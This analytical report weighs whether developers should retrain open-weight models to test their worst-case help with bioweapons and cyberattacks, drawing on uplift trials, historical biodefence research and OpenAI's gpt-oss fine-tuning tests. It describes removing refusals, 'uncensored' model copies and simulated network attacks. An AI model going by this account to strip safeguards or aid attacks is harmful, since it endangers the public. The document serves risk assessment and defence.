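There seems to be no published laboratory trial like this with models released in 2026. Newer models' higher test scores are a reason for concern, but o3 already had impressive scores when it gave novices so little help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The null result describes one generation of models, used by beginners with little training, and it should count for less as models and their users improve.

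The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker might work for years instead of weeks, recruit a trained biologist or get help from other people.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera uses arithmetic to argue that help with some steps of an attack will rarely change the outcome. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan works less than 1% of the time. If a model raises the chance for one step to 90%, the plan still works only about 1.4% of the time.

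The result is very different if the help is spread evenly across the steps. If a model made every step 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the pooled estimate from the trial, each step would have a 71% chance and the whole plan about 9%, more than eleven times the original figure. This calculation is too simple because it treats the steps as independent, when a person who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next. The trial also didn't find an even spread. The models seemed to help with cell culture and did little for DNA assembly, and Hong and colleagues put the gain for the central sequence at only about 1.3 times. But a later model that gave correct advice at every stage could move attackers from Olvera's case towards the one where help is spread evenly.

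Even a large improvement in laboratory success may also lead to a smaller increase in the risk of an actual outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This is an informed guess, and the same group had expected far more people to succeed in the first trial than did.

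### Small steps that add up

Even if each open model adds very little to the ones before it, the total can become large. In the invented example below, a novice using the internet alone has a 1% chance of success, and each new open model multiplies that chance by 1.2.

| Open models released | Chance of success | Added by the latest model (percentage points) | Compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
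| 0 | 1.0% | none | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 2.1% | 0.3 | 2.1 times |
| 8 | 4.3% | 0.7 | 4.3 times |
| 13 | 10.7% | 1.8 | 10.7 times |

With one release every three months, the chance passes 10% in a little over three years, without any sudden jump. Active Site's trial had only slightly better than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling, so a trial of that size would almost certainly fail to detect the increase from any single release.

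OpenAI itself has warned that a series of open releases could pose this danger. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases, but they cautioned that the frontier could reach High or Critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". They thought even small open models might reach the High level if AI kept improving at a similar pace.

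Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet alone or the open models of a particular year, catches the slow rise. A government or an industry group that sets rules for all developers needs this comparison, because its decision affects the whole series of models. For predicting what a single release will change, the right comparison is with existing models. If three rivals have already published models just as good as a developer's new one, withholding it would protect almost nobody, even if it scores far above the fixed baseline.

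Defenders could keep track of the total by running a full worst-case test on every fourth release, say, against the same baseline each time. In the table, that would show a doubling after the first four models and another after the next four, with about a quarter of the testing.

### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025) that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. By amateurs he means people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The estimate does not apply to open models below that level of capability, and he made it before Hong and colleagues published their trial.

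The figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year is an average over many possible futures, in most of which no such attack succeeds. Greenblatt assumes that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that these models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19.

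Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain. It depends heavily on how many people would want to commit such an attack and be at least slightly competent, and on whether a few widely reported attempts would inspire others. He says relevant experts hold similar views, but he knew of no public formal model. One reader calculated that epidemics and pandemics since 1900 have killed an average share of the population each year that would equal about 2.4 million people today. Greenblatt's figure would add roughly 4% to that.

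Greenblatt's estimate also compares a world with these open models to one in which nobody releases them and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If attackers can get the same help from closed models, open models are responsible for fewer of the deaths. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models despite their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions during 2025, according to Hindustan Times. If those precautions work, an unrestricted open model adds more to what attackers can already do.

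It is unclear whether any open model has reached Greenblatt's threshold. When he wrote the essay, he thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, a closed model, would exceed companies' safety thresholds if someone elicited its abilities well. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to o3, and their results are a reason to lower that figure, but only somewhat, because most of them were far from expert at getting help from a model.

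Greenblatt expects such releases to cause deaths, but he does not think the people most worried about AI takeover should campaign against them. He thinks open models help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so by his calculation even a small reduction in that risk outweighs the deaths. Someone who thinks a takeover is far less likely could accept his estimate of the deaths and still oppose release. Greenblatt also says it would be unacceptable for companies to release open models without testing them effectively for this danger.

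## The case against defenders drawing out the capability

Premise 4 of the argument for looking first rests partly on the common excuse that if one person refuses to do something, someone else will do it. A defender who trains a model to be more dangerous, in order to study it, claims to do little harm because attackers would do the same. Two British philosophers examined this excuse in the 1970s, and it needs stronger support than a confident guess about what other people would do.

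### George and the keener chemist

In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, but George says he opposes such warfare. In the passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, the colleague answers that the job and the laboratory will remain if George refuses, and that the post will go to another candidate who would pursue the research with more zeal.

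If only results matter, George should accept, since his family gets an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he thought people have projects and commitments of their own, as a parent is committed to one particular child and not to children in general. George's opposition to these weapons is such a commitment, and the colleague asks him to set it aside because of what a stranger would do.

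An engineer at an AI company could refuse to train a model to help with biological weapons for the same reason, even if a colleague would then do the work. But that is a reason for the engineer not to take part, not for the company to cancel the test. The two cases also differ in purpose, since George's laboratory is trying to make better weapons, while a developer tests a model before release to find out whether releasing it is safe.

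George has a stronger excuse than the defenders in one respect, because there is only one post and by taking it he keeps the keener chemist out. A company that trains a dangerous version of its own model doesn't stop anyone else from training another. It can claim at most that its version makes no difference, and any benefit has to come from what people do with the warning.

### When a replacement excuses the act

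Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, found the excuse very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the same difficulty. A person who cares only about consequences can condemn an act only if it changes the outcome, and sometimes no single person's act seems to change anything.

Even on those terms, the excuse works only if the substitute is real, equally able and equally quick. If the older chemist invented the rival to persuade George, then by accepting, George gives the laboratory a chemist it would not otherwise have had. If the rival exists but is incompetent, George adds whatever he can do that the rival can't. If the rival is just as good but couldn't start for three years, George gives the laboratory three extra years of research.

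The claim that attackers will elicit the capability anyway depends on their being as able as the testers. But a worst-case test that finds nothing is reassuring only if the testers are better than any likely attacker. If such testers succeed, they may have made a model that no attacker would have made. The developer can still justify the test by its benefits, but it can't also say that the resulting model would have existed anyway.

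Glover also considered effects that spread through other people, which he called spirals. According to Pomona College, an act that seems to make no difference does make one when there are spirals. If a leading laboratory treats training dangerous models as a normal part of safety work, smaller companies with weaker security may copy it. A refusal can spread too. Glover thought acts of moral independence make it easier for others to resist social pressure.

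In another of Glover's examples, called the "Baked Bean Bandits" in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred bowls. Nobody could notice the loss of a single bean, but the bowls end up empty. Under his principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. Similarly, ten laboratories might each let slip a hint that is useless alone, and attackers could put the hints together.

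### A substitute who was largely imaginary

Governments have used this excuse for real weapons research, and at least once they were badly wrong about how far their enemies had got. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes how a committee of American scientists decided in 1942 that defence against biological weapons "necessitates a knowledge of the offense". The United States and Britain had little evidence about enemy programmes, so they assumed that their enemies had already made any advance they were making. According to one intelligence estimate, it was "safe to assume" that Germany was much further ahead in work on anthrax.

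Germany turned out not to have the programme they had imagined. By the end of the war, the American programme had cost more than $44 million (about $500 million in 2006 prices) and was larger and more sophisticated than the German or Japanese efforts. Okutani says the assumption about Germany led to work that was unnecessary in hindsight.

The research also did little for defence at first. The only successful vaccine the programme developed and produced during the war protected cattle against rinderpest, and that project began as purely defensive. By 1969 the United States had an arsenal of biological weapons but few usable medical defences against them, partly because after 1950 the military wanted weapons to deter an attack, which is a different aim from studying a threat.

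Intelligence agencies have also made the opposite mistake. Cross and Carus point out in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025) that Western governments seem to have had no idea how extensive Japan's programme was. American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme near the end of the Cold War. So a defender who doubts that a capable attacker exists can also be wrong.

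Cross and Carus add that poorly sourced reports of German activity did more to justify the American programme than to cause it, because leading scientific advisers already saw biological weapons as a promising new form of warfare. People who want to do some research have a motive to believe that someone else is about to do it. It is fair to suspect the same motive when an AI laboratory says that attackers will soon retrain its model, and the laboratory can best answer that suspicion with evidence about attackers.

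### The dispute over building threats to study them

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such programmes internationally. The treaty lets countries keep small amounts of dangerous material for protective purposes, but it doesn't say how far they may go in studying an attack. On September 4, 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that had tested the limits of what the treaty allows.

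- In Clear Vision, a contractor working for the CIA built a small bomb to a Soviet design and tested how it spread harmless substitutes for a biological agent.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency investigated whether a terrorist could assemble a production plant from commercial equipment without anyone noticing. The plant made only harmless bacteria.
- Jefferson, a Defense Intelligence Agency project, aimed to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already described in a journal.

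In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006), Enemark warns that all public knowledge of the projects seems to come from one team of journalists. Accounts also differ on how far Project Jefferson got. Enemark writes as though the strain was made, while Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) calls the project a plan.

Enemark thinks Clear Vision probably broke the treaty. The treaty allows biological agents for protective purposes but bans weapons and delivery devices designed for hostile use, whatever their owner intends. He compares the bomb to a rifle used to stir paint, which is still designed to fire bullets. He finds Bacchus questionable and Jefferson the easiest to defend, because it copied a threat that already existed. The Bush administration maintained that all three were legal because their purpose was defensive.

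The Department of Homeland Security then set up a permanent centre for this kind of work, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC). Petro and Carus (2005) defended its programme in *Biological threat characterization research*, arguing that officials often have to assess biological threats from unclear or late information, while advances in biology keep lengthening the list of possible dangers. Without experiments to show which dangers are real, a government can't tell where to spend its money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007), they also wanted strict rules to keep the research within the law.

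Okutani's account gives them some support. When the centre's staff ranked 28 disease-causing agents by risk, they found that some accepted beliefs about the agents had no published scientific basis. The centre also identified a threat to the water supply and told the Department of Agriculture, which made a simple change to a standard without having to publicise the reason.

Tucker opposed most of this research. He argued that it overestimated terrorists' skills, since the public evidence showed al-Qaeda making only rudimentary attempts with well-known agents. He also warned of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an enemy will approach a technical problem as the analyst would. A laboratory can spend years preparing for the attack its own scientists would design and be unready for a cruder one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*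 (2008) similarly objects that such assessments usually gave little or no weight to adversaries' actual capabilities.

Tucker also worried about how the work looked from abroad. Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004), in *Biodefense crossing the line*, responded to slides that the centre's deputy director had shown at a military conference on pest control. One slide summarised the centre's tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", a list that Enemark says would describe a weapons programme equally well. The three critics feared that some of the planned work would cross from defence into offence and break the treaty, which Leonard had negotiated as head of the American team.

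An official at the department replied that the centre would not make pathogens more harmful for "what-if" studies, and would consider such work only if it had validated information that somebody else had already done it. Tucker answered that other countries can see what a laboratory is able to do but not what it intends, so they may start similar programmes to be safe. Enemark cites Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet weapons programme, to show how little a statement of intent can achieve. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement that the American programme was over.

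Tucker allowed one exception. If another country had already made an engineered pathogen, the United States might need to test its drugs and vaccines against it, with the president's authorisation and after a review by several agencies. Otherwise he preferred treatments that work against many diseases and a faster response to new ones, neither of which requires building the threat first. Leitenberg (2009), in *Assessing the Threat of Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism*, also listed the concern that official alarm could prompt terrorists to take an interest in these weapons.

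### How far the comparison holds for AI models

Much of Tucker's case applies to AI. Mirror-imaging is a problem for worst-case tests because engineers at a large company may try the methods they know best while an attacker finds a simpler one. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a laboratory training a model to help with biological weapons intends to publish a safety report or to use the model. If the laboratory belongs to a government, other governments may reasonably wonder which it intends.

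Tucker proposed declaring every project, including the secret ones, and withholding only the technical details that would help an attacker. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss by announcing its tests and describing its methods in general terms. Critics of the biodefence centre also objected that its own department decided whether its work complied with the treaty, and they wanted other agencies or the White House involved. METR's review of OpenAI's methods provided some outside scrutiny, although OpenAI could reject METR's recommendations.

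The comparison is flawed because the scientists behind Jefferson weren't about to give the public anthrax. The developer of an open-weight model is about to give everyone the starting material, and attackers then need only the skill and money to alter it. It is therefore easier to believe that someone else will elicit the capability than it was to believe in the German programme in 1942. If nobody creates a new pathogen, it may never exist, but attackers will have the model whether or not defenders study it.

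A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can also spread on its own, whereas a stolen language model does nothing until someone runs it. In biology, that person still has to do the laboratory work, and the models of 2025 gave novices little measurable help with it. An accident with a model is therefore less frightening than one with a virus. This is less reassuring for cyberattacks, where the model may be able to carry out much of the attack itself.

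The law also differs, because the Biological Weapons Convention covers agents, toxins, weapons and delivery equipment, and a language model doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. This means developers don't face the legal objection that Enemark raised against Clear Vision, but also that no treaty limits what they may train.

### Uncovering an ability and creating one

Enemark's distinction between copying a known threat and inventing a new one applies fairly well to models. He objected most strongly to research that made a threat "not known to exist anywhere but in a loyal scientist's imagination". In one case he describes, government-sponsored scientists repeated a published experiment that had made an animal virus more dangerous. They then found a drug treatment that worked against it in mice, and later applied the same enhancement technique to a related virus that can infect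 people. Repeating the experiment helped them prepare for a danger that others could already reproduce, but the later work may have created a new one.

Removing refusals is like the first step, because it is cheap and teaches the model nothing new. Someone who steals a defender's copy with the refusals removed saves a little money and effort. Defenders have a strong case that this version would have existed anyway.

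Training a new ability into a model is different, because the altered weights may then contain something the public weights do not. The testers may have spent months choosing specialist material, rewarding good answers and discarding versions that didn't work. A thief gets the result in a single file, and might be able to run the model even if they could never have repeated the training. Whereas an inventory can reveal a missing vial, the laboratory may not notice a stolen model, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

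The extra training doesn't always add anything, as Gopal and colleagues found with their virology papers, so the danger of theft depends on whether the test succeeds. If a strong team's best efforts don't make the model more useful to an attacker, the attacker would gain little by stealing it.

The more dangerous a retrained model proves to be, the more attackers gain by stealing it, and withholding the original can increase that gain. Suppose a developer trains a dangerous version of an unreleased model and then decides to keep the original private. Attackers have neither version, so stealing the dangerous one would give them the capability the developer meant to withhold. If the developer had released the original, the theft would save them only the work of retraining it. A developer who finds a serious danger should therefore guard or destroy the altered copy at least as carefully as it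 guards the original.

There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing a model that defenders had made more dangerous. The nearest precedent is the anthrax posted to American media offices and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. In 2008 the US government accused Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence centre at Fort Detrick, who died before he could stand trial. According to Harris (2008), genetic analysis showed that the powder was a formulation first made at that centre. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described the laboratory that apparently produced the powder as far more capable than any terrorist group. If the government was right, the attacker was an insider who could use what the defenders had made without needing to match their skill.

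Tucker warned in 2004 that trusted insiders were a greater risk than burglars. By June of that year, more than 11,000 people in the United States had permission to work with the most dangerous biological agents, and background checks can't catch everyone who might misuse them. Far fewer people probably have access to an altered AI model. But outside auditing, which makes a test more credible, can also make theft easier, because each auditor who receives a copy adds staff and computers to secure.

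Defenders can reduce the risk by stopping early. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, took on a project to decide when biological threat experiments are worth funding and when officials know enough to stop them. Under a similar rule for models, developers would stop testing once they knew enough to decide on release. If a developer has promised to withhold any model that reaches a certain level of danger, it can stop training when the model reaches that level. Training it further to find out how much more dangerous it could become wouldn't change the decision, but it would increase the harm a thief might do with the model.

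### Whether ignorance is an excuse

Supporters of looking first reply that ignorance excuses only people who had no reason to suspect a problem or no reasonable way to check for one. Someone who sells a used car without testing the brakes can't escape blame for a crash by saying he didn't know they were faulty. A developer who expects attackers to retrain its model has a reason to suspect a problem, and usually has better means of checking than the attackers do.

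On this view, the more certain a developer is that attackers will find a capability, the weaker ignorance becomes as an excuse. The developer can't justify studying the model by arguing that attackers are certain to find the danger, then claim after an attack that nobody could have foreseen it. As p, the chance that attackers succeed alone, rises, the developer has a stronger justification for looking and deserves more blame for not looking.

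Even when attackers are very capable, the reply only gives grounds for blaming a developer who releases a model without checking it. It gives no grounds for blaming a developer who neither checks the model nor releases it. An academic who had no part in the release doesn't share the developer's responsibility, although a government laboratory may have a separate duty to protect the public.

If attackers aren't very able, the chance of misuse is lower and ignorance is easier to forgive. But people still have to check for unlikely dangers when the harm would be great and the check is cheap. The quantities from the earlier calculation can show roughly where the duty ends, with one change. If a thief takes the altered model, the developer's decision to withhold the original can't prevent the resulting harm. So let t be the extra chance of an attack through theft, and let s apply only to attacks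 that would have happened without it. Testing is then worthwhile if

psH > tH + c,

or, dividing through by sH,

p > (t + c/H)/s.

The table gives the lowest value of p at which testing is worthwhile, again with invented numbers. The cost of testing is assumed to be a fiftieth of the harm from an attack.

| Share of harm prevented (s) | No risk of theft | Theft adds 0.5 percentage points | Theft adds 5 percentage points |
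|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, model not yet released | 2.2% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.2, model already public | 10% | 12.5% | 35% |

A developer who can still withhold the model should test it even if attackers have only a 3% chance of success, provided the altered copy is reasonably secure. If the harm were ten times as great and testing cost the same, the 2.2% threshold would fall to about 0.2%. Greater harm lowers the threshold much less when theft is likely, because it also makes theft more damaging. Even with ten times the harm, p would have to exceed about 5.8% if theft added 5 percentage points.

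The developer also can't assume that attackers are weak. How much skill an attacker needs depends on the model, and the developer may not know how easily a new model's knowledge can be drawn out until someone tries. It can begin by removing refusals, which takes little effort and produces little worth stealing, and then decide whether the model's answers justify going further. Releasing the model without even this step is hard to justify, whatever the developer believes about attackers.

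The case for looking first is much weaker when a laboratory wants to train new abilities into a model that is already public. The laboratory can no longer prevent the release, so s is probably low, and success would leave it with a file worth stealing. In the table's worst case, the work is worthwhile only if attackers have a better than one-in-three chance of succeeding on their own. The laboratory needs good evidence that capable attackers exist and needs to know who would use the warning.

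## What OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss found

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. Their paper is the fullest public account of a developer doing this before release. It is also useful evidence on p, the chance that attackers succeed without help, because it shows how much each change to the model achieved and roughly what it required.

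Wallace and colleagues tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, but they thought gpt-oss was too far below the High level in that area for extra training to close the gap.

### The attacker in the tests

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had a seven-figure dollar budget for retraining gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. Its testers were probably better equipped than this attacker, because they used the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

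OpenAI made three main versions of gpt-oss. For the first, it only removed the refusals. It gave the second extra training in biology as well, with a web browser to look things up, and trained the third on computer security puzzles. It compared these versions with o3, one of its closed models, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a version of gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 should be below High too. This left little room for error in biology, where METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025.

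### Refusals and biology

After fine-tuning to remove its refusals, the model declined close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The effect was most obvious on long written questions about creating biological threats. The released model had scored zero on these, while the retrained biology model did better than human experts, who scored about 20%.

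The table compares the retrained model with experts on four biology tests, using expert scores from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong expert" is one at the 80th percentile.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things specialists learn from practice or colleagues | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answer | Between the two |
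| ProtocolQA | Finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a strong one | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the mistake in a procedure that isn't online | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

gpt-oss did well on written knowledge but worse at diagnosing failed experiments, even after OpenAI trained it further on this. The 2025 laboratory trial had a similar result, with o3 and other closed models of the time giving beginners little measurable help at the bench. gpt-oss also can't read images, which limits its use to someone who needs advice about what they are seeing in the laboratory.

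The retrained model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower than o3 on the other three tests. It was generally the strongest open model, though usually by a small margin. On TroubleshootingBench, both it and the original gpt-oss were clearly ahead of the other open models, so on that test attackers gained something from the release even without retraining.

SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's wider assessment, which included experts questioning the model directly, placed the retrained gpt-oss below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI later tested both itself and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, although nobody had trained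 either for harm. An attacker who wanted this level of help could therefore have got most of it by downloading a rival model.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether filtering the training data had made a difference. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. The researchers expected o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability but without that halving, to do better in biology, but it didn't. They suggest that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they didn't test this, and they say restoring the filtered documents might strengthen the model. The comparison is mildly discouraging for AISI's hopes for filtering, at least for a filter this light.

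### Cybersecurity

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or cracks a code to find hidden text. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges that were rated high school or college level or had no rating, and held out the professional-level challenges for testing. The training raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the resulting score was three percentage points below o3's.

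OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four of them easy. These are simulated networks where a model has to chain several steps, as an intruder would. Wallace and colleagues report that every model scored 0% unless it was given hints, whereas OpenAI reports in the model card that the models failed even with hints. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.

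A test on which every model scores zero can't show whether the training helped. OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times, and 30 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The result is good evidence that the retrained model could not break in reliably, but it might still succeed occasionally.

Training helped so little for several reasons. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to use its web browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from misjudging how long a command would run, mishandling tools or dropping a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in the general skills needed to avoid such mistakes. If weakness in these skills is what holds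 a model back, open models will get better at hacking as they get better at ordinary long tasks, whether or not anyone trains them to attack.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They got this figure by extending a curve beyond their results. In their formula, the share of challenges solved after k attempts is

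1 − (1 − r)^(k^a),

where r is the success rate of one attempt and a describes how independent the attempts are. Suppose r is 5%. If a is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance and the model reaches 75% after about 27 attempts. If a is 0.5, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and needs about 730. Small errors in a therefore change the estimate a lot. The model card describes 16 attempts per challenge, so if the curve rests on those, 367 is a long way outside the data.

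A well-resourced attacker may be able to make hundreds of attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws on their own machines. On someone else's network, each attempt would give defenders a chance to notice. Repetition also works only when the attacker can recognise a success. In a security challenge, finding the hidden text proves that the attempt worked, but a novice with 367 different answers to a biology question has no quick way to tell which is right. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model vote on biology answers, but this didn't raise the scores.

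### What the tests could have missed

Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to retrain the rival open models, so they compared a retrained gpt-oss with rivals that hadn't been retrained. This probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which made the comparison a cautious basis for judging its release. But they also didn't learn how dangerous DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 could become with retraining, and an attacker can start with whichever open model responds best to it.

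Two other weaknesses in the tests could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was, and a patient attacker could improve on both. The training datasets were fairly small and had gaps. The cyber data, for example, was strong on codebreaking but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The testers also gave the model only basic tools, while other researchers have got better results by dividing the work among several copies of a model.

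Most of the tests used harmless tasks, such as correcting an ordinary laboratory procedure, as stand-ins for the difficult steps in an attack. These tasks are a reasonable way to compare models, but they can't show whether a person using the model would manage to hurt anyone. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Wallace and colleagues write that their results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". In the 2025 abstract, they said only that the results contributed to the decision to release. The newer claim may well be true, but it also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how able those people are, which Wallace and colleagues didn't measure.

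### METR's review

METR reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR edited the passage about what counts as High to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It initially gave the reviewers an early draft with results for o4-mini, so they commented on the method before seeing its results on gpt-oss. Because of these limits, the review is useful for checking how OpenAI elicited the model's abilities, but less useful for checking whether the final result was right.

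METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent. It counts five of them as implemented and the sixth, clear criteria for High, as partly addressed. OpenAI has still not published its thresholds. Their absence matters more because the judgement may have depended heavily on a single test, ProtocolQA. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests. An early version of ProtocolQA overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop the test from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

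The published counts of accepted advice don't agree. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight:

- five of seven on elicitation;
- two of six on additional tests;
- one of three requests for other information;
- none of the one on mitigation.

OpenAI's count covers all the outside reviewers, who also included SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent, which may be where METR's figure of nine comes from. But if METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent, the other reviewers would have marked six as urgent after making only five, which is impossible. OpenAI and METR must have grouped or labelled the advice differently.

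### Which gains ordinary attackers could repeat

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to removing refusals and using the web browser. An attacker needs far less than a seven-figure budget for either. The table separates the gains by what they seem to require. The last column is an inference, since Wallace and colleagues didn't report what each step cost.

| Change | Result | Who could probably repeat it |
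|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Refusals near 0%, general ability kept | A skilled individual, or anyone who downloads an altered copy |
| Adding a web browser | Helped in biology, hardly at all in cybersecurity | Someone with basic programming skills |
| Specialist biology training | Some further gain, still below experts at finding laboratory mistakes | A team with biologists, data and a large budget |
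| Cyber training | No clear gain | A professional team, for little reward |
| Hundreds of attempts per task | Perhaps 75% of professional challenges | Anyone with enough computing power, if failures don't give them away |

For refusal removal, p is close to 1. By the time OpenAI published its tests, people had already posted "uncensored" versions of several open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But users who lack the skill can download a model that someone else has modified. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on such models.

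Giving the model a browser is nearly as easy. OpenAI had already trained the released gpt-oss to search the web, and it published basic software for connecting the model to its tools. An attacker could build on both, though without all of the extra browsing training that OpenAI gave the retrained version.

Specialist training is harder for attackers to reproduce. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the biology data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. They could also draw on material that OpenAI had developed with biosecurity specialists. Few attackers could do the same, so p is much lower for whatever this training added, which in 2025 wasn't very much. The tests therefore support a limited version of the claim that attackers will elicit the capabilities anyway. Attackers would easily get most of what OpenAI got, because most of it was already in the released model.

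The reason the expensive part gained so little is less clear. gpt-oss may have been near the limit of what retraining could achieve, in which case a rich attacker would fail too. Or OpenAI's data may have been too thin. An attacker with better data might then do noticeably better, and p for added ability would be higher than the tests suggest. Wallace and colleagues also set out to learn how easily others could repeat their methods, but OpenAI left cost estimates for later.

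### Open models since gpt-oss

The 2025 scores are out of date, and the open models that have replaced gpt-oss are considerably stronger. No one seems to have published a test of a maliciously retrained version of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 4. The public evaluations of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 cover the models more or less as their developers supplied them, a practice that Wallace and colleagues criticised.

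AISI tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and published the results on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The best two American models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders. Still, in 2025 even o3 had failed all of OpenAI's cyber ranges without help, including the easy ones.

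Kimi K3 was weaker at turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In 41 tasks, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. As with gpt-oss, an attacker would have little reason to remove refusals for cyber tasks, so a retraining test would mostly measure whether extra practice helps. Such practice hardly helped gpt-oss, but a model that already gets halfway through a long attack may gain more.

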